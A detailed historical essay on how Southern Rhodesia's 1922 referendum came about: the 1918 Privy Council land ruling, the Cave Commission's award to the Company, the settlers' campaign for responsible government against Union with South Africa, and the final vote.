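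### Who paid, and the protests that followed

According to Hansard (1919), the society paid the full cost of the Africans' case, about £7,000. The elected members' case cost about £10,000, of which £5,000 came from public revenue. The Legislative Council had asked for this money in 1914 to present the case of "the inhabitants and people of Rhodesia". Wedgwood objected in Parliament that Africans paid into the same revenue, but none of it had been spent on protecting their interests. Amery answered that the Crown already safeguarded them and that the society had chosen to intervene. The Company refused to ask the Council to vote the society's costs.

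Amery's answer is hard to reconcile with the hearing. In 1914 the Colonial Office had suggested that the Crown might intervene on behalf of African rights, but in 1918 the Crown's lawyers claimed the land for the Crown.

The ruling meant that Africans did not own even the reserves. In theory an African could buy land on the same terms as a settler, but Whitehead notes that few could. A commission appointed in 1914 had recommended taking about a million acres from the reserves, and the British government approved this in 1920. A critic quoted in Hansard (1920) complained that all three commissioners were present or former Company officials. The society campaigned for a full inquiry into African land, and 45 MPs signed an appeal to the prime minister in January 1920. In February another MP asked for a committee to consider resettling the dispossessed, and Amery replied that there was "no occasion"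 for one (Hansard, 1920).

Some Ndebele protested directly. Nyamanda, Lobengula's eldest son, petitioned King George V in 1919. According to a column in Bulawayo24, he asked the King for a Matabele protectorate and refused the Company's offer of enough land for his personal needs. The columnist adds that he wrote to leading chiefs to demand more land for the people, and was prepared to buy it if the Company would not provide it.

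Historians disagree about how much support Nyamanda had. Terence Ranger called his campaign the National Home Movement. R. S. Roberts, writing in the History Society of Zimbabwe's *Heritage of Zimbabwe* (2005), thinks this name makes it sound too much like an organisation. He describes Nyamanda as a difficult, solitary man who had lost his post as a salaried chief and wanted land, cattle and position for himself and his close relatives. Roberts also argues that outsiders from the Mfengu community partly used him for their own ends. But he accepts that Nyamanda wanted Matabeleland to have a separate status like that of Barotseland, a kingdom in Northern Rhodesia whose royal family had kept a special position. That demand was political as well as personal to his family, and it did not depend on the property argument that Scott had lost.

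The authorities gave Nyamanda no encouragement. In April 1920 the official in charge of African affairs at Bulawayo advised that he was "not and never will be" entitled to call himself the official head of the Ndebele. The idea of a royal leader persisted, however. According to Hansard (1922), an MP asked Winston Churchill, then Secretary of State, whether the Ndebele might have Lobengula's young grandson as their chief.

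### What the Company could claim instead

The Company complained that it had spent heavily in the belief that it owned the land, and that taking the land away would be unfair. The judges did not accept this as a reason to make it the owner, but they found that it had a right to its money back.

The judges compared the Crown to a landowner who wants to develop an estate but will not pay the early costs or do the work, and so employs an agent. If the agent has to spend his own money to carry out his instructions, the law presumes that the landowner must repay him unless they have agreed otherwise. The Crown and the Company had not. Their 1894 agreement covered the form of the administration but not repayment. Nobody suggested that the Company should also receive a fee for governing. It had valuable mineral rights that good government would make more valuable, and the judges thought this explained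 why it had not asked for one.

The Crown's best evidence against repayment came from 1898. That February the Company proposed that past and future deficits should become a charge on the country and eventually a public debt. In July the Secretary of State declined to promise this, and pointed out that the Company already possessed "all the assets of the country". The judges read his reply narrowly, as refusing to load a debt onto a small population that did not yet govern itself, but not as cancelling the Company's right to recover its spending from land sales. In any case, the Attorney-General had conceded during the hearing that the deficits, "so far as legitimate", would one day have to become a public debt.

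While the Company governed, it could sell unalienated land and use the proceeds to repay itself for proper administrative spending, in past years as well as the current one. The elected members had wanted to limit the money to current costs. If the Crown ended the Company's rule, the Company could seek repayment of the remaining balance from the Crown. The Crown could pay from later land sales, or from public funds if it gave the land away.

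Suppose the Company had covered £100,000 of deficits properly incurred in governing, then sold land for £40,000. It could set the £40,000 against what it had spent. If the Crown then ended the Company's rule, it could claim the remaining £60,000 but no more, however much the unsold land was worth. The shareholders could therefore no longer count on any profit from the land beyond the cost of government.

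The judges agreed with the settlers that the Company did not own the land, but rejected their claim that it must pass to the next government. The elected members had described the land as an endowment for the country's future. Lord Sumner replied that an administrator who gives up his post normally hands the property back to whoever appointed him, and that the Crown had made no advance commitment about the land. The Crown could give it to a new settler government, sell it, or use it for something else. A settler government was therefore not assured of the land, and it might also inherit the debt.

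The Spectator (1918) called the judgment "a model of good law and good sense". In October 1918 the Secretary of State, Walter Long, told Parliament that no further immediate action on the judgment seemed necessary (Hansard, 1918). The judges had declined to decide the size of the deficits, which items counted as proper spending or the terms of repayment, and a commission under Lord Cave later had to work out the sum.

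Lord Buxton, a former High Commissioner, was less impressed than The Spectator. Hansard (1923) records that in July 1923 he told the House of Lords that the Privy Council had taken four years over the case and then left its conclusions "very obscure". The judges were not responsible for all of the delay, since they gave their answer within three months of the hearing. His complaint about obscurity was fair. In the same speech he described the coming payment to the Company as mainly for its interest in the unalienated land, although the judges had held that it had no estate in that land.

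## How the referendum came to be called, 1918 to 1922

The ruling of July 1918 meant that the Company would never own the unalienated land in the country it governed. As long as it had expected to own the land, it could treat deficits as an investment, because spending on roads and settlers raised its value. Now land sales could at best repay money the Company had already spent, so it refused to fund any more deficits. According to Lee's article for the Central Africa Historical Association, settlers reasoned that if the country had to live on its own revenue, they might as well run it themselves.

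Money for public works was short because the British government did not let the territory raise public loans. Ethel Tawse Jollie, the Responsible Government Association's organising secretary, complained in September 1920 that Kenya had been able to borrow £5 million. According to Lowry (1989), in *The Life and Times of Ethel Tawse Jollie*, she thought the demand for self-government had arisen partly because public works could not be paid for out of revenue.

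The directors had thought about selling before the judges ruled. Lowry reports that in July 1917 Jameson told shareholders the board would consider any offer for the two Rhodesias and thought one was most likely to come from the Union. The ruling made a sale more urgent, since the Company now needed to establish how much the Crown owed it and to find a successor able to pay.

### The Cave Commission

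The Company sent the Colonial Office provisional accounts in November 1918 and July 1919, and asked for a decision as soon as possible. On 17 July 1919 Lord Milner, Secretary of State since January, appointed Lord Cave, Lord Chalmers and Sir William Peat to examine the Company's records in London and Rhodesia. According to Hansard (1919), they had to work out what the Crown would have owed if the Company had stopped governing on 31 March 1918, the date of its latest balance sheet.

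The Spectator (1921) gave the Company's claim to the pound, as £7,886,117 plus interest at 5%. The Dominion's *Rhodesia* (1921) put it at £7,866,000, but that figure came by cable and probably contains a wrong digit.

The Company wanted interest on each yearly deficit, counted from the middle of that year, as Amery explained in Hansard (1920). Even at simple interest, the amount claimed for a £100,000 deficit from 1898 would have nearly doubled by March 1918. The commissioners refused all the interest and took about £3.45 million off the main account. On 20 January 1921 they reported that the Company would have been entitled to £4,435,225.

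The award was not yet a debt, because the Company was still governing. The amount was also provisional, since officials still had to assess and deduct the value of land that the Company had taken for its own business or granted for something other than cash.

An exchange in Hansard (1921) shows how much depended on the valuation. Wedgwood, the MP who had questioned the costs of the land case, said the Company had granted 15,920,000 acres for something other than cash, and Churchill, who had by then replaced Milner, accepted this as roughly correct. Wedgwood also cited 7s. 6d. an acre as the Company's own average value. At that price the land was worth £5.97 million, and the Company would have owed the Crown about £1.5 million. At 1s. 8d. an acre, the average price of the Company's land sales between 1908 and 1911, it was worth only about £1.3 million, which would have left the Company some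 £3.1 million of the award. Wedgwood said the Company had offered to allow about £100,000. Churchill could not say how 7s. 6d. compared with the land's value when the Company granted it, and he did not expect the Crown to end up with a surplus.

*Europe and Africa* points out that the commissioners did not decide who should pay. Churchill told Wedgwood that he did not think the British taxpayer would pay, because the assets were said to be sufficient. Wedgwood feared that this would mean selling or mortgaging African land.

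The uncertainty made South Africa the most attractive successor for the Company. A settler government would start with a small revenue and other debts, while the Union was a much larger state whose leaders wanted the territory. Lee cites a letter from one of the directors and concludes that entry into the Union offered the Company its best chance of a satisfactory settlement.

### The election of 1920

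Milner also wanted Southern Rhodesia to join the Union, but for political reasons. He thought its British settlers would strengthen Jan Smuts, soon to be South Africa's prime minister, against the Afrikaner nationalists. In May 1919 the elected members asked whether the territory was financially fit for self-government. Milner replied in August that responsible government was "outside the pale of practical politics", and that they should carry on under the Company until the situation was clearer.

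Some Colonial Office staff had a different objection. In a 1919 minute quoted in *Southern Rhodesia and responsible government*, Sir Henry Lambert wrote that it was "without precedent" to give 30,000 whites responsible government over a million Africans. He thought Natal's experience up to 1910 showed how difficult it would be.

Milner's refusal was less firm than it sounded. Hansard (1920) records that two weeks later Lord Buxton, the High Commissioner, told an audience in Salisbury that Milner's views were "necessarily provisional". In private, according to Lowry, he encouraged the Responsible Government Association to "return to the attack".

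The reply nevertheless divided the Association. John McChlery, its first president, said he would support Union if Britain refused responsible government. Coghlan, who had become president in June, was willing to consider representative government, with an elected council under the Crown but no ministers answerable to the council. When the settlers voted on 30 April 1920, they could therefore choose among candidates who supported responsible government, representative government, Union or continued Company rule.

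The electorate had also grown. A 1919 ordinance gave women the vote on the same terms as men, and let a married woman qualify through her husband's income or property unless the marriage was polygamous. It added 3,467 women to the roll, which had 12,096 voters by the election.

Lee gives the Association 12 of the 13 elected seats, while *Europe and Africa* gives it 11. The constituency results explain the difference:

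| Elected as | Seats |
|---|---|
| Responsible Government Association | 9 |
| Joint candidate of the Association and the Labour Party | 2 |
| Independent Labour | 1 |
| Independent | 1 |

The first two rows add up to the 11 seats that the Association won on its own ticket. Twelve of the 13 members shared its main aim, responsible government. The twelfth must be Francis Hadfield, who stood for Independent Labour in Bulawayo South and beat the Association's candidate there. The member who did not share that aim was R. A. Fletcher, a farmers' leader who had helped to start the Association and then left it. He won the Western district by 192 votes to 190, with another 94 going to a Labour candidate.

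Every candidate who stood for continued Company rule lost the election, as a minister confirmed (Hansard, 1920). Opinion on Union was harder to judge from the result, because only three or four candidates had stood for it. Lee thinks that voters in many places were voting against the Company rather than for any particular successor.

On 12 May Coghlan asked the new Council to request responsible government under the Supplemental Charter of 1915. Tawse Jollie, whom Lowry identifies as the first woman to sit in a parliament of the overseas empire, seconded the motion. It passed by 12 votes to 5. Eleven of the twelve supporters were elected members, which was enough for an absolute majority. The twelfth was the Postmaster-General, according to the Otago Daily Times' *South Africa* (1920), although he sat as a Company nominee.

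### Milner's delay and the loan

The settlers had now met the charter's voting condition, but the Crown still did not have to agree. Milner first replied that he had to wait, partly for the Cave Commission. The Council expressed its disappointment, as Amery acknowledged in Hansard (1920). In private, Milner admitted that the agitation could "no longer be staved off".

In a memorandum of December 1920, which the Council received in January, he accepted responsible government in principle but thought the situation in South Africa too uncertain to grant it yet. The Company would stay until after the next election, due in 1923. If the new Council repeated the request, the British government would grant it by October 1924. This conceded very little, because the Company's ten-year extension ended that month anyway, and the Crown could then end Company rule without a request from the settlers.

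Milner also offered a development loan of £150,000 a year for three years. He was willing to receive a delegation if the elected members disagreed with his timetable, but warned them that talks would delay the loan.

The loan changed the Company's interests again. The Company had wanted to give up the government mainly to avoid spending more of its own money. Lee argues that now that the money would come from Britain, the Company preferred to stay on and give settlers time to come round to Union. Smuts also gained from delay, because he believed Rhodesians would choose Union if they had longer to consider it. Coghlan had nothing to gain from delay, because he already had the majority he needed and would have to win it a second time under Milner's plan.

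The elected members welcomed the loan but rejected the delay. They proposed a referendum instead of another general election because they feared that the Company's nominees could decide the matter if the Association lost seats. The request needed at least ten votes from the 13 elected and 6 nominated members, so the Association could have won nine elected seats, more than two-thirds, and still failed. In a referendum it would need only a simple majority.

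### Churchill and the Buxton Committee

Milner left office in February 1921 without settling the matter, and Churchill took over. Dougal Malcolm, one of the Company's directors, expected Churchill to have little sympathy for the Company but a good deal for Union. As a junior minister, Churchill had helped to give the former Boer republics self-government in 1906 and 1907, and Malcolm thought Churchill would see the Union as the result of that work.

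Malcolm judged Churchill's sympathies correctly, but Churchill's first decision helped Coghlan. On 7 March Churchill appointed a committee under Buxton, whom Lee describes as perhaps the official most sympathetic to responsible government. According to *Europe and Africa*, Churchill asked the committee to advise "when and with what limitations (if any)" Britain should grant responsible government, and how to make the change. The wording more or less implied that Britain would grant it, and did not mention Union or continued Company rule.

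The committee's report appeared in May. A press cable, *Future of Rhodesia*, reported that the committee considered the principle settled by the last election. The committee recommended that a delegation of elected members come to London to discuss a constitution, and that the settlers then vote on the draft. If they approved it, the Crown would annex the territory and grant self-government. The Spectator (1921) approved of giving voters a draft constitution to judge instead of an abstract principle.

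The committee proposed to give the new government less than the settlers wanted. A Land Board would control the unalienated land, through the High Commissioner, until the Company had received its award. The colony would also take on £1.5 million of past capital spending, at a cost of about £100,000 a year. The Rhodesia Union Association told voters that such burdens were unbearable, while Coghlan believed the country could support an estimated debt of £2 million.

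Sir Francis Newton's support made Coghlan's position more credible. Newton had been the Company's treasurer and had stood against one of the Association's candidates in 1920, but he now joined the Association. The Company was surprised and attributed his change of mind to the report and to Herbert Stanley, the High Commissioner's Imperial Secretary, whom it also suspected of influencing the report. *Political Change in Rhodesia* (1975) likewise describes the report as reflecting the civil servants' views. If that is right, opinion in the Colonial Office had changed considerably since Lambert's minute of 1919.

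The elected members accepted the committee's proposals, and Churchill invited their delegation to come at once, according to Hansard (1921). Tawse Jollie hoped that voters would see a constitution before the end of the year.

### How Union got onto the ballot

Smuts disliked the committee's plan because it set an early vote for or against responsible government and gave him no time to win support for Union. He had won a larger majority in South Africa's election that February, after his party merged with the mainly English-speaking Unionists, and this encouraged his supporters in Rhodesia. He suggested to Churchill that the referendum cover every option, including Union. The suggestion was awkward for Churchill because the advocates of Union had lost heavily in 1920.

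Fletcher made a similar proposal in the Legislative Council on 25 May. He wanted the British government to find out what terms South Africa would offer. Coghlan opposed him. Tawse Jollie said it would be "exceedingly undignified" for a Council whose majority rejected Union to go to South Africa and discuss it. She argued that the Unionists could put their case at the first election under self-government. Fletcher withdrew his motion.

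In June the Rhodesia Union Association claimed 1,500 members, and over the following weeks it collected signatures to a petition for a Union option. Lee, who uses reports in the Rhodesia Herald, puts the total at 8,104 signatures, and Lowry puts it at 8,154.

Either number was large for a country where 6,928 people had voted the year before. But the signatures did not show that most settlers wanted Union. In October 1922, 5,989 people voted for it, so if every signature was genuine, more than 2,000 signatories did not vote for Union. Tawse Jollie later wrote that many firm supporters of responsible government had signed. She also complained that nobody knew who had paid for such an efficient campaign, and blamed the campaign for delaying self-government by a year.

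Churchill discussed Union with Smuts during the Imperial Conference in London that summer and received a delegation from the Rhodesia Union Association before Coghlan's arrived. When the elected members reached London in October, Churchill used the petition to press them to accept Union as an option, and they agreed.

Company rule was not on the ballot because by then nobody was asking for it as a permanent arrangement. Voters had defeated all its candidates in 1920, and the Buxton Committee had started from that result. The Company did not want to pay for the government, and its directors hoped to stay only until opinion turned towards Union.

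The committee's original plan would still have given the Company's supporters a reason to vote against the constitution. If the settlers had rejected it, the Company would presumably have remained in charge until somebody found a replacement. Tawse Jollie expected the elected members to resign in that case and their opponents to put their own policy to a general election. Once Union became the alternative, either result would end the Company's rule.

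### The London delegation and the Referendum Ordinance

Four elected members went to London: Coghlan, McChlery, William Leggate and Fletcher. Tawse Jollie stayed behind. The Resident Commissioner suspected that her colleagues were jealous of her and resented the way she treated them in party meetings. The others chose to include Fletcher as a courtesy to the opposition, which Tawse Jollie later thought was a mistake.

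The delegates stopped in Cape Town on the way to London. Lowry reports that Smuts offered Coghlan a cabinet post in return for his co-operation, while Lee writes that it was other influential South Africans, including the mining magnate Abe Bailey, who tried to win him over. No one met the delegates when they arrived in London, and Churchill asked them not to entertain the press.

Coghlan did well in the negotiations. He had to accept union with South Africa as an option on the ballot, but he came home in January 1922 with a draft constitution to show the voters. Smuts complained that Coghlan had "played his cards well" and beaten both the British government and the Company.

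Churchill seems to have been unsure later why he had agreed. *Southern Rhodesia and responsible government* records that in 1927 he told Godfrey Huggins, a future prime minister of the colony, "I still don't know why I did it". The order of events may partly explain his decision. Churchill had handed the question to a sympathetic committee within weeks of taking office, and he had already invited the settlers to discuss a constitution by the time he came to favour Union in earnest.

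The Unionists tried to exploit McChlery's lack of enthusiasm for the draft, and he later left the Association. But they still had no South African offer to compare with the draft. Another group of Rhodesian delegates, including Unionists, visited Smuts early in 1922. They were pleased with his willingness to help but brought back no definite terms. *Europe and Africa* says that South Africa agreed to terms in April, but the official version did not reach Rhodesia until July.

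Part of the delay came from Smuts's difficult negotiations with the Company. Lee thinks Smuts was probably also holding back the terms to postpone the vote, so that the Unionists could build support. The Buxton Committee had suggested a referendum early in 1922, and that date had already passed.

Coghlan refused to wait any longer for the Union terms. Late in the Legislative Council's session, he introduced the Referendum Ordinance, the law needed to hold the vote. The delay now worked against Smuts, because if he kept holding back his terms, the settlers might have to vote without seeing them, when they could already read the constitution. The terms came in July, which gave the Unionists about three months to campaign on them before polling day, 27 October.

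## The two offers and the campaign, 1922

The draft constitution that Coghlan had brought back from London was to take effect as Letters Patent, a document in which the monarch grants powers. The Crown issued the final version on 1 September 1923. *The Constitution* (1923) prints that version with its amendments up to 1938 and dates the changes in marginal notes. Most of the clauses on the assembly have no such note, so they date from 1923.

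### Responsible government

The Buxton Committee had suggested Natal's constitution of 1893 as a model. According to the May 1921 press cable *Southern Rhodesia*, the committee wanted a cabinet of six and, because the white population was so small, a single chamber of 26 to 30 members. The Letters Patent closely followed these proposals. Voters would elect an assembly of 30 for up to five years, and the Governor would appoint no more than six ministers, who would have to obtain seats in the legislature within four months. Ministers would need the assembly's support to raise and spend money, so the settlers would gain the power to replace their government.

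The assembly could change most of the constitution if two-thirds of all its members, 20 of the 30, voted for the change and the Crown then approved it. It could not change the amendment rule itself, the list of bills reserved for London, the Governor's salary, or sections 39 to 47, on the administration of Africans.

The Governor could sign most bills into law himself, but Section 28 required him to reserve for London's approval any bill that placed Africans under "conditions, disabilities or restrictions" from which people of European descent were free. He could sign such a bill himself only if he already had instructions on it, or if a clause in it delayed its effect until the Crown approved. A reserved bill lapsed if approval did not come within a year. Bills on the supply of arms, ammunition and liquor to Africans were exempt. The Crown could also cancel any law within a year of the Governor's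 signature.

Some of the safeguards in the 1938 text were added after the vote. In 1937 the Crown added the rule that reserved changes to the Land Apportionment Act, the 1930 law that divided the country's land by race. In the same year it replaced sections 39 to 46 and revoked section 47, having amended them in 1930 and 1931. The board of trustees that holds the African reserves in the 1938 text therefore does not show what the settlers voted on. The 1923 version of section 28 also listed two kinds of reserved bill that the Crown removed in 1930 and 1934. One of these reservations probably protected the Company's minerals, since Churchill had promised them special protection.

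The main known change between the draft and the final version concerned land. According to a Cape Times report of December 1921, cited in Mlombo's *Southern Rhodesia's relationship with South Africa, 1923-1953* (2017), Coghlan's delegation had agreed in London that the British government would have a say in how the colony managed the unalienated land. The final Letters Patent instead gave the land outside the reserves to the Governor for the colony's public service, in return for £2 million, a term the voters of 1922 had not seen.

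The Letters Patent did not protect the African vote. They kept the existing voting qualifications but let the assembly change them by ordinary law. A bill raising the income test for everyone would contain no racial condition, so section 28 would not clearly require the Governor to reserve it. Some Africans had seen the danger. According to Lee's article for the Central Africa Historical Association, the Bantu Vigilance Society petitioned in August 1921 for Africans to keep their right to vote, for the High Commissioner to keep his influence, and for the constitution to provide for Native Councils.

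### The terms for joining South Africa

The Evening Star's *Southern Rhodesia* (1922) printed the main Union terms from a Cape Town cable. Southern Rhodesia would become the Union's fifth province and be called Rhodesia. The table compares the terms with the alternative.

| | Responsible government | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Law-making | Assembly of 30 in Southern Rhodesia | South African Parliament, with 10 Rhodesians in the Assembly and 5 in the Senate; a provincial council of 20 |
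| Money for development | British loan of £150,000 a year, already agreed for three years | At least £500,000 a year for ten years |
| Income tax | Set locally | Rhodesian exemption kept for three years, then South African rules |
| White immigration | Controlled locally | South African law |

Ten seats was a generous number for Southern Rhodesia's small white population. According to Davies's *If Rhodesia Had Entered the Union in 1922*, the territory had 12,085 white adult men, about 1,200 per seat. It would have gained another seat for each additional 3,250 men, up to a maximum of 17. Reaching 17 would have required 34,835 men and, by Davies's estimate, a white population of about 90,000. Southern Rhodesia still had only 82,382 white people in 1946.

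The £500,000 a year was for railways, public works, irrigation and land settlement. The cable calls it a grant, but Lee refers to development loans. South Africa would also pay a special subsidy of £50,000 a year for ten years, on top of what every province received.

Smuts promised that there would be no organised recruiting of African workers in Rhodesia for the other provinces. Lee describes the limit as a ban on recruiting for the Rand goldfield anywhere north of latitude 22° south, a line close to Southern Rhodesia's southern border. The promise was meant to reassure settlers who employed Africans, but it only partly did. African workers could still go south on their own for the Rand's higher wages, and a provincial government could not have stopped them.

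The civil servants' union, the Public Services Association, asked both sides to guarantee that staff would keep their existing rights. It also asked the Unionists for security for staff who spoke only English, and for the right to retire on a full pension if the government transferred them. Both sides agreed. But the Unionists could not remove the staff's worry about future promotion, because English and Dutch would have equal standing in the public service.

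The terms for railwaymen were vaguer at first. When the existing railway companies wound up, their staff would move to South African conditions, with their pensions secure. The men petitioned for more, and by early October South African Railways had offered them the same guarantees as civil servants. The Responsible Government Association had not decided whether a Rhodesian government would buy the railways soon, so it could promise only to protect the men's accrued rights if that happened.

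Keller, the secretary of the Rhodesian railway workers' union, went with the delegation to Smuts and came back "keenly disappointed". He objected that South African law restricted railwaymen's right to strike, and that a man could face a railway board of enquiry as well as a court. He also pointed out that promotion would depend on speaking both languages and that nobody had guaranteed the higher Rhodesian wages.

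### What Smuts offered the Company

Smuts agreed to pay the Company £6,215,000, plus interest at 5% for the two years to the end of March 1924. The interest comes to £621,500, so Mlombo gives the price as £6,836,500. In return, South Africa would get the Rhodesian railways, about 66 million acres of unalienated land, and the public buildings, telegraphs and telephones. The agreement depended on Rhodesia joining by the end of those two years.

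The Company would keep its ranches and other commercial property. It would also keep its minerals for the time being, because the South African negotiators thought its price too high, but the published terms said South Africa would buy them as soon as circumstances allowed. According to Mlombo, the British government also agreed to drop its claim for £2 million it had advanced to the Company for war expenses.

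*From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* (2022) uses the papers of Philip Lyttelton Gell, the Company's chairman from 1917 to 1920, to show how the directors came to favour this deal. One of them, Baron d'Erlanger, secretly contacted the South African government in 1917, and most of the board did not learn of it until January 1919. By 1922 the directors preferred Union mainly because it would bring more money immediately. Under responsible government they expected to wait years for the Cave award of £4.4 million, which earned no interest. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because Smuts was buying the railways as well as the land. But shareholders had good reason to want cash soon, because they had never received a dividend and their shares had fallen from more than £8 in 1895 to ten shillings in October 1921.

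Several directors also feared that a settler government would target the Company's minerals and railways despite the protection Churchill had promised. Malcolm was more optimistic. At the end of July 1922 the board recommended Union to an extraordinary meeting of shareholders.

The deal still needed approval in South Africa. In April, Smuts had ruled out a referendum there and said both Houses of Parliament would vote on the terms, according to Taranaki Daily News' *South African Union* (1922). The Nationalists, the mainly Afrikaner opposition led by J. B. M. Hertzog, protested in August. Auckland Star's *Rhodesia and the Union* (1922) reports their complaints that Smuts had not consulted Parliament, that Rhodesia would get too many seats for its population, and that the cost was too high. These complaints support the Unionists' claim that the terms were generous. They also showed Rhodesians,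 before anyone had voted, that a large South African party opposed the terms.

### The case for Union

The Unionists' first argument was financial. They had warned about the colony's debts, and could now also point to South Africa's offer of at least £5.5 million over ten years. At Gwelo in August, Smuts told settlers to look at South-West Africa, now Namibia, where he said two years of South African capital had brought progress. William Ormsby-Gore, a British MP, also favoured Union because he thought the territory would otherwise be burdened with debt. Wedgwood complained that the British government was using Southern Rhodesia's finances to force it into Union.

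Union with South Africa also offered Southern Rhodesia easier access to its largest neighbouring market. In 1921, by Mlombo's figures, South Africa sent goods worth £2,881,000 to Rhodesia and took only £477,000 worth in return. In April 1922 some members of the South African Parliament called for a tax on Rhodesian cattle, arguing that cheaper land allowed Rhodesian farmers to undersell South African ones. As a province of the Union, Southern Rhodesia would not face such a tax, and most of its producers would gain from lower South African railway rates.

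Unionists did not accept that their opponents were the better British loyalists. Like Milner, they argued that Rhodesia would strengthen Smuts against the Nationalists, who might take South Africa out of the Empire. By 1924, by-elections had cut Smuts's majority to eight, and he called an early election and lost to an alliance of the Nationalists and the Labour Party. Davies calculates that ten Rhodesian supporters would have given Smuts a majority of 18, and thinks he would then have waited until 1926, when the economy had recovered. Davies admits that this is speculation, but the Nationalists made a similar calculation in 1922. Mlombo cites a newspaper report that Hertzog was nervous about the extra seats Smuts would gain.

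The mining companies also feared that the "wild men" of the Responsible Government Association would pay for self-government by taxing companies, and that this would damage mining and trade.

### The case for responsible government

Coghlan's supporters replied that ten members could not protect Rhodesia in a South African Assembly of more than 140. They could also point out that if self-government failed, the colony could still join South Africa later, whereas a province would have no obvious way to leave. This was probably their best argument, because it did not depend on predicting South African politics.

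They had a good case on tax as well. Rhodesia did not tax salaries below £1,000 a year, and Smuts had promised to keep the exemption for only three years. South Africa's finances were in trouble. Sir Lewis Michell, one of the Company's directors, wrote privately in December 1921 that the country was reaping "the harvest of ten years extravagance". He thought an increase in income tax almost certain and expected South Africa to struggle to borrow large sums in London. If he was right, Smuts would have had difficulty finding £500,000 a year for Rhodesia.

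The equal status of English and Dutch worried people who spoke only English, and some South African politicians gave them reason to. In July 1922 D. F. Malan, a Nationalist member of Parliament, demanded teaching in both languages if Rhodesia joined. He warned the government of "serious trouble" if it meant to apply the language clause only in certain parts of the country.

The two countries' politicians made opposite predictions about poor whites, the landless and mostly Afrikaans-speaking people whom many settlers wanted to keep out. The Responsible Government Association said that poor whites would flood into Rhodesia and that much of the development grant would buy them farms. South African Nationalists claimed that Smuts would let Rhodesia exclude them and would bring in settlers from England to win votes. Davies thinks we can't know who was right. The terms allowed white people to move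 freely between the two countries, so Rhodesia would have lost its power to turn them away. But Natal had stayed largely English-speaking since it joined the Union in 1910, even though Afrikaners had moved there, which suggests that the Association exaggerated.

The Rand strike gave the Association evidence that was hard to rebut. Mine owners had proposed wage cuts and replaced some white workers with lower-paid African workers, and in early 1922 white miners went on strike. In March the strike became an armed revolt. Smuts declared martial law and used troops and aircraft to crush it, leaving 157 dead and 687 wounded by one count that Mlombo cites. A Rhodesian delegation in Cape Town at the time heard Hertzog blame Smuts in Parliament for the bloodshed. Keller wrote in the railwaymen's journal that Smuts's footsteps "drip with blood", and listed earlier shootings of strikers and Africans.

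Settlers also feared that Afrikaner nationalists would one day govern South Africa. This was reasonable, since Hertzog's party had won 45 seats in 1921 and took power in 1924. But the Association's campaigners extended this fear into hostility towards Afrikaners in general. They denied being "anti-Dutch", but L. P. Raaff, a well-respected Afrikaner supporter, resigned because he thought antipathy to his nationality had become part of the platform. Tawse Jollie warned Coghlan that this side of the campaign was going too far and losing votes.

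In *Whiteness is not enough*, Cussans uses newspapers and letters from the campaign to argue that white Rhodesians saw themselves as distinct from white South Africans. If they did, birthplace does not explain it, since the 1921 census counted 11,634 settlers born in South Africa and 10,544 born in Great Britain. Most of those born in South Africa were of British descent, though, and many could share the Association's dislike of Afrikaner politics.

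One of the Association's pamphlets, *Referendum Issues*, compared life under each government in two lists. It described the ten seats as "a few more votes in Parliament" and said that women would have no vote under Union. South African women did not have the vote, but the Unionists had assured Rhodesian women that they would keep theirs. The pamphlet could have said more accurately that no woman could sit in the South African Assembly, so Tawse Jollie could not have stood for election to it.

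The pamphlet also promised to protect "native labour supplies" from the south. Both sides discussed Africans mainly as workers whom Rhodesian employers did not want to lose. According to Mlombo, neither side tried to find out what most Africans thought. The Association did hold meetings for Coloured voters (people of mixed descent), and Coghlan promised them that self-government would not harm their rights.

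### Money, newspapers and visitors

The Unionists had more money than their opponents. The Rhodesia Union Association received help from South Africa, the Company and local mining companies. Sir Drummond Chaplin, the Company's Administrator, suggested to a South African politician that the association would be more active if it "were to receive a little encouragement". Malcolm was pleased that J. G. McDonald, a leading Unionist, was becoming busier, and proposed to give him "some help quietly through the Goldfields", a mining company. He added that the Company should not be seen to be involved.

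The Colonial Office also wanted the Company to stay out of sight, because voters who suspected its influence might turn against Union. It particularly hoped the Company would not organise a newspaper campaign. Lee finds there was such a campaign, although the historian of the main Rhodesian newspaper company denied it. The reporting was strongly biased towards Union, but she thinks it changed few votes.

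Some employers put pressure on their staff. At the Wankie coal mine the general manager, an active Unionist, secured the resignation of the Association's local secretary. The Association's Banket branch reported that a London board had instructed staff at a local mine to vote for Union. Lee could not tell how common this was. McDonald later complained that employers had not pushed hard enough.

The Unionists had money but were not good campaigners. Chaplin, who wanted them to win, thought they lacked enthusiasm and effective speakers, and that their organisation in Salisbury was poor. He accused the other side of aggressive and often unscrupulous tactics. The Association had louder supporters and used "trained hecklers" at meetings. It also raised money, and according to one of its letters, Indian residents had promised to "subscribe handsomely".

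The Unionists hoped that Smuts could make up for their weaknesses. McDonald had wanted him to come and win over the "wobblers", and in August Smuts toured the country for three weeks. Evening Star's *Rhodesia and the Union* (1922) reports an enthusiastic reception and a belief that he had greatly improved the prospects of Union. Although he was campaigning for Union, he told one audience that the decision was entirely theirs and that nobody would try to influence them. Privately, he told a friend that most opinion was still against Union. He called the settlers "little Jingoes", meaning noisy British patriots, and said South Africa should assimilate them as soon as possible.

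Lee thinks the effect of Smuts's visit had worn off by October. Smuts then sent Rhodesian voters a last-minute address that strongly criticised the Letters Patent, and this only increased hostility to Union.

Private lobbying of the railwaymen worked better. As late as 6 October a public meeting of railwaymen in Bulawayo passed an almost unanimous vote of confidence in the Responsible Government Association. Around that time two envoys from South African Railways, one of them the general manager's personal secretary, travelled along the line and met the men privately. Little evidence survives of what they said. Lee thinks they probably talked about pay. South African wages were 3s. 3d. a day lower, but most railwaymen there could make up the difference through piece-work bonuses. The larger South African railway also offered better chances of promotion and safer pensions.

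The Association's speakers had made the envoys' work easier by promising lower railway rates and estimating that they could cut spending by £500,000. Railwaymen could take this as a warning of longer hours and less pay. By 16 October the Resident Commissioner was reporting that the envoys had changed many of the men's minds. On polling day the Bulawayo Chronicle reported that the Unionists expected to win a large majority of the railway vote.

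## Who voted for what, and why

On 27 October 1922, responsible government received 8,774 votes (59%) and union with South Africa received 5,989 (41%). Officials rejected another 93 papers. The majority was 2,785, so union would have won by one vote if 1,393 of the winning voters had chosen it instead.

The electoral roll had 18,810 names, and 79% of those registered voted. *Southern Rhodesia and responsible government* puts the population at about 30,000 whites and almost a million Africans, so a little under 2% of the population was registered to vote. Fewer than 1% of inhabitants voted for responsible government, the option that won.

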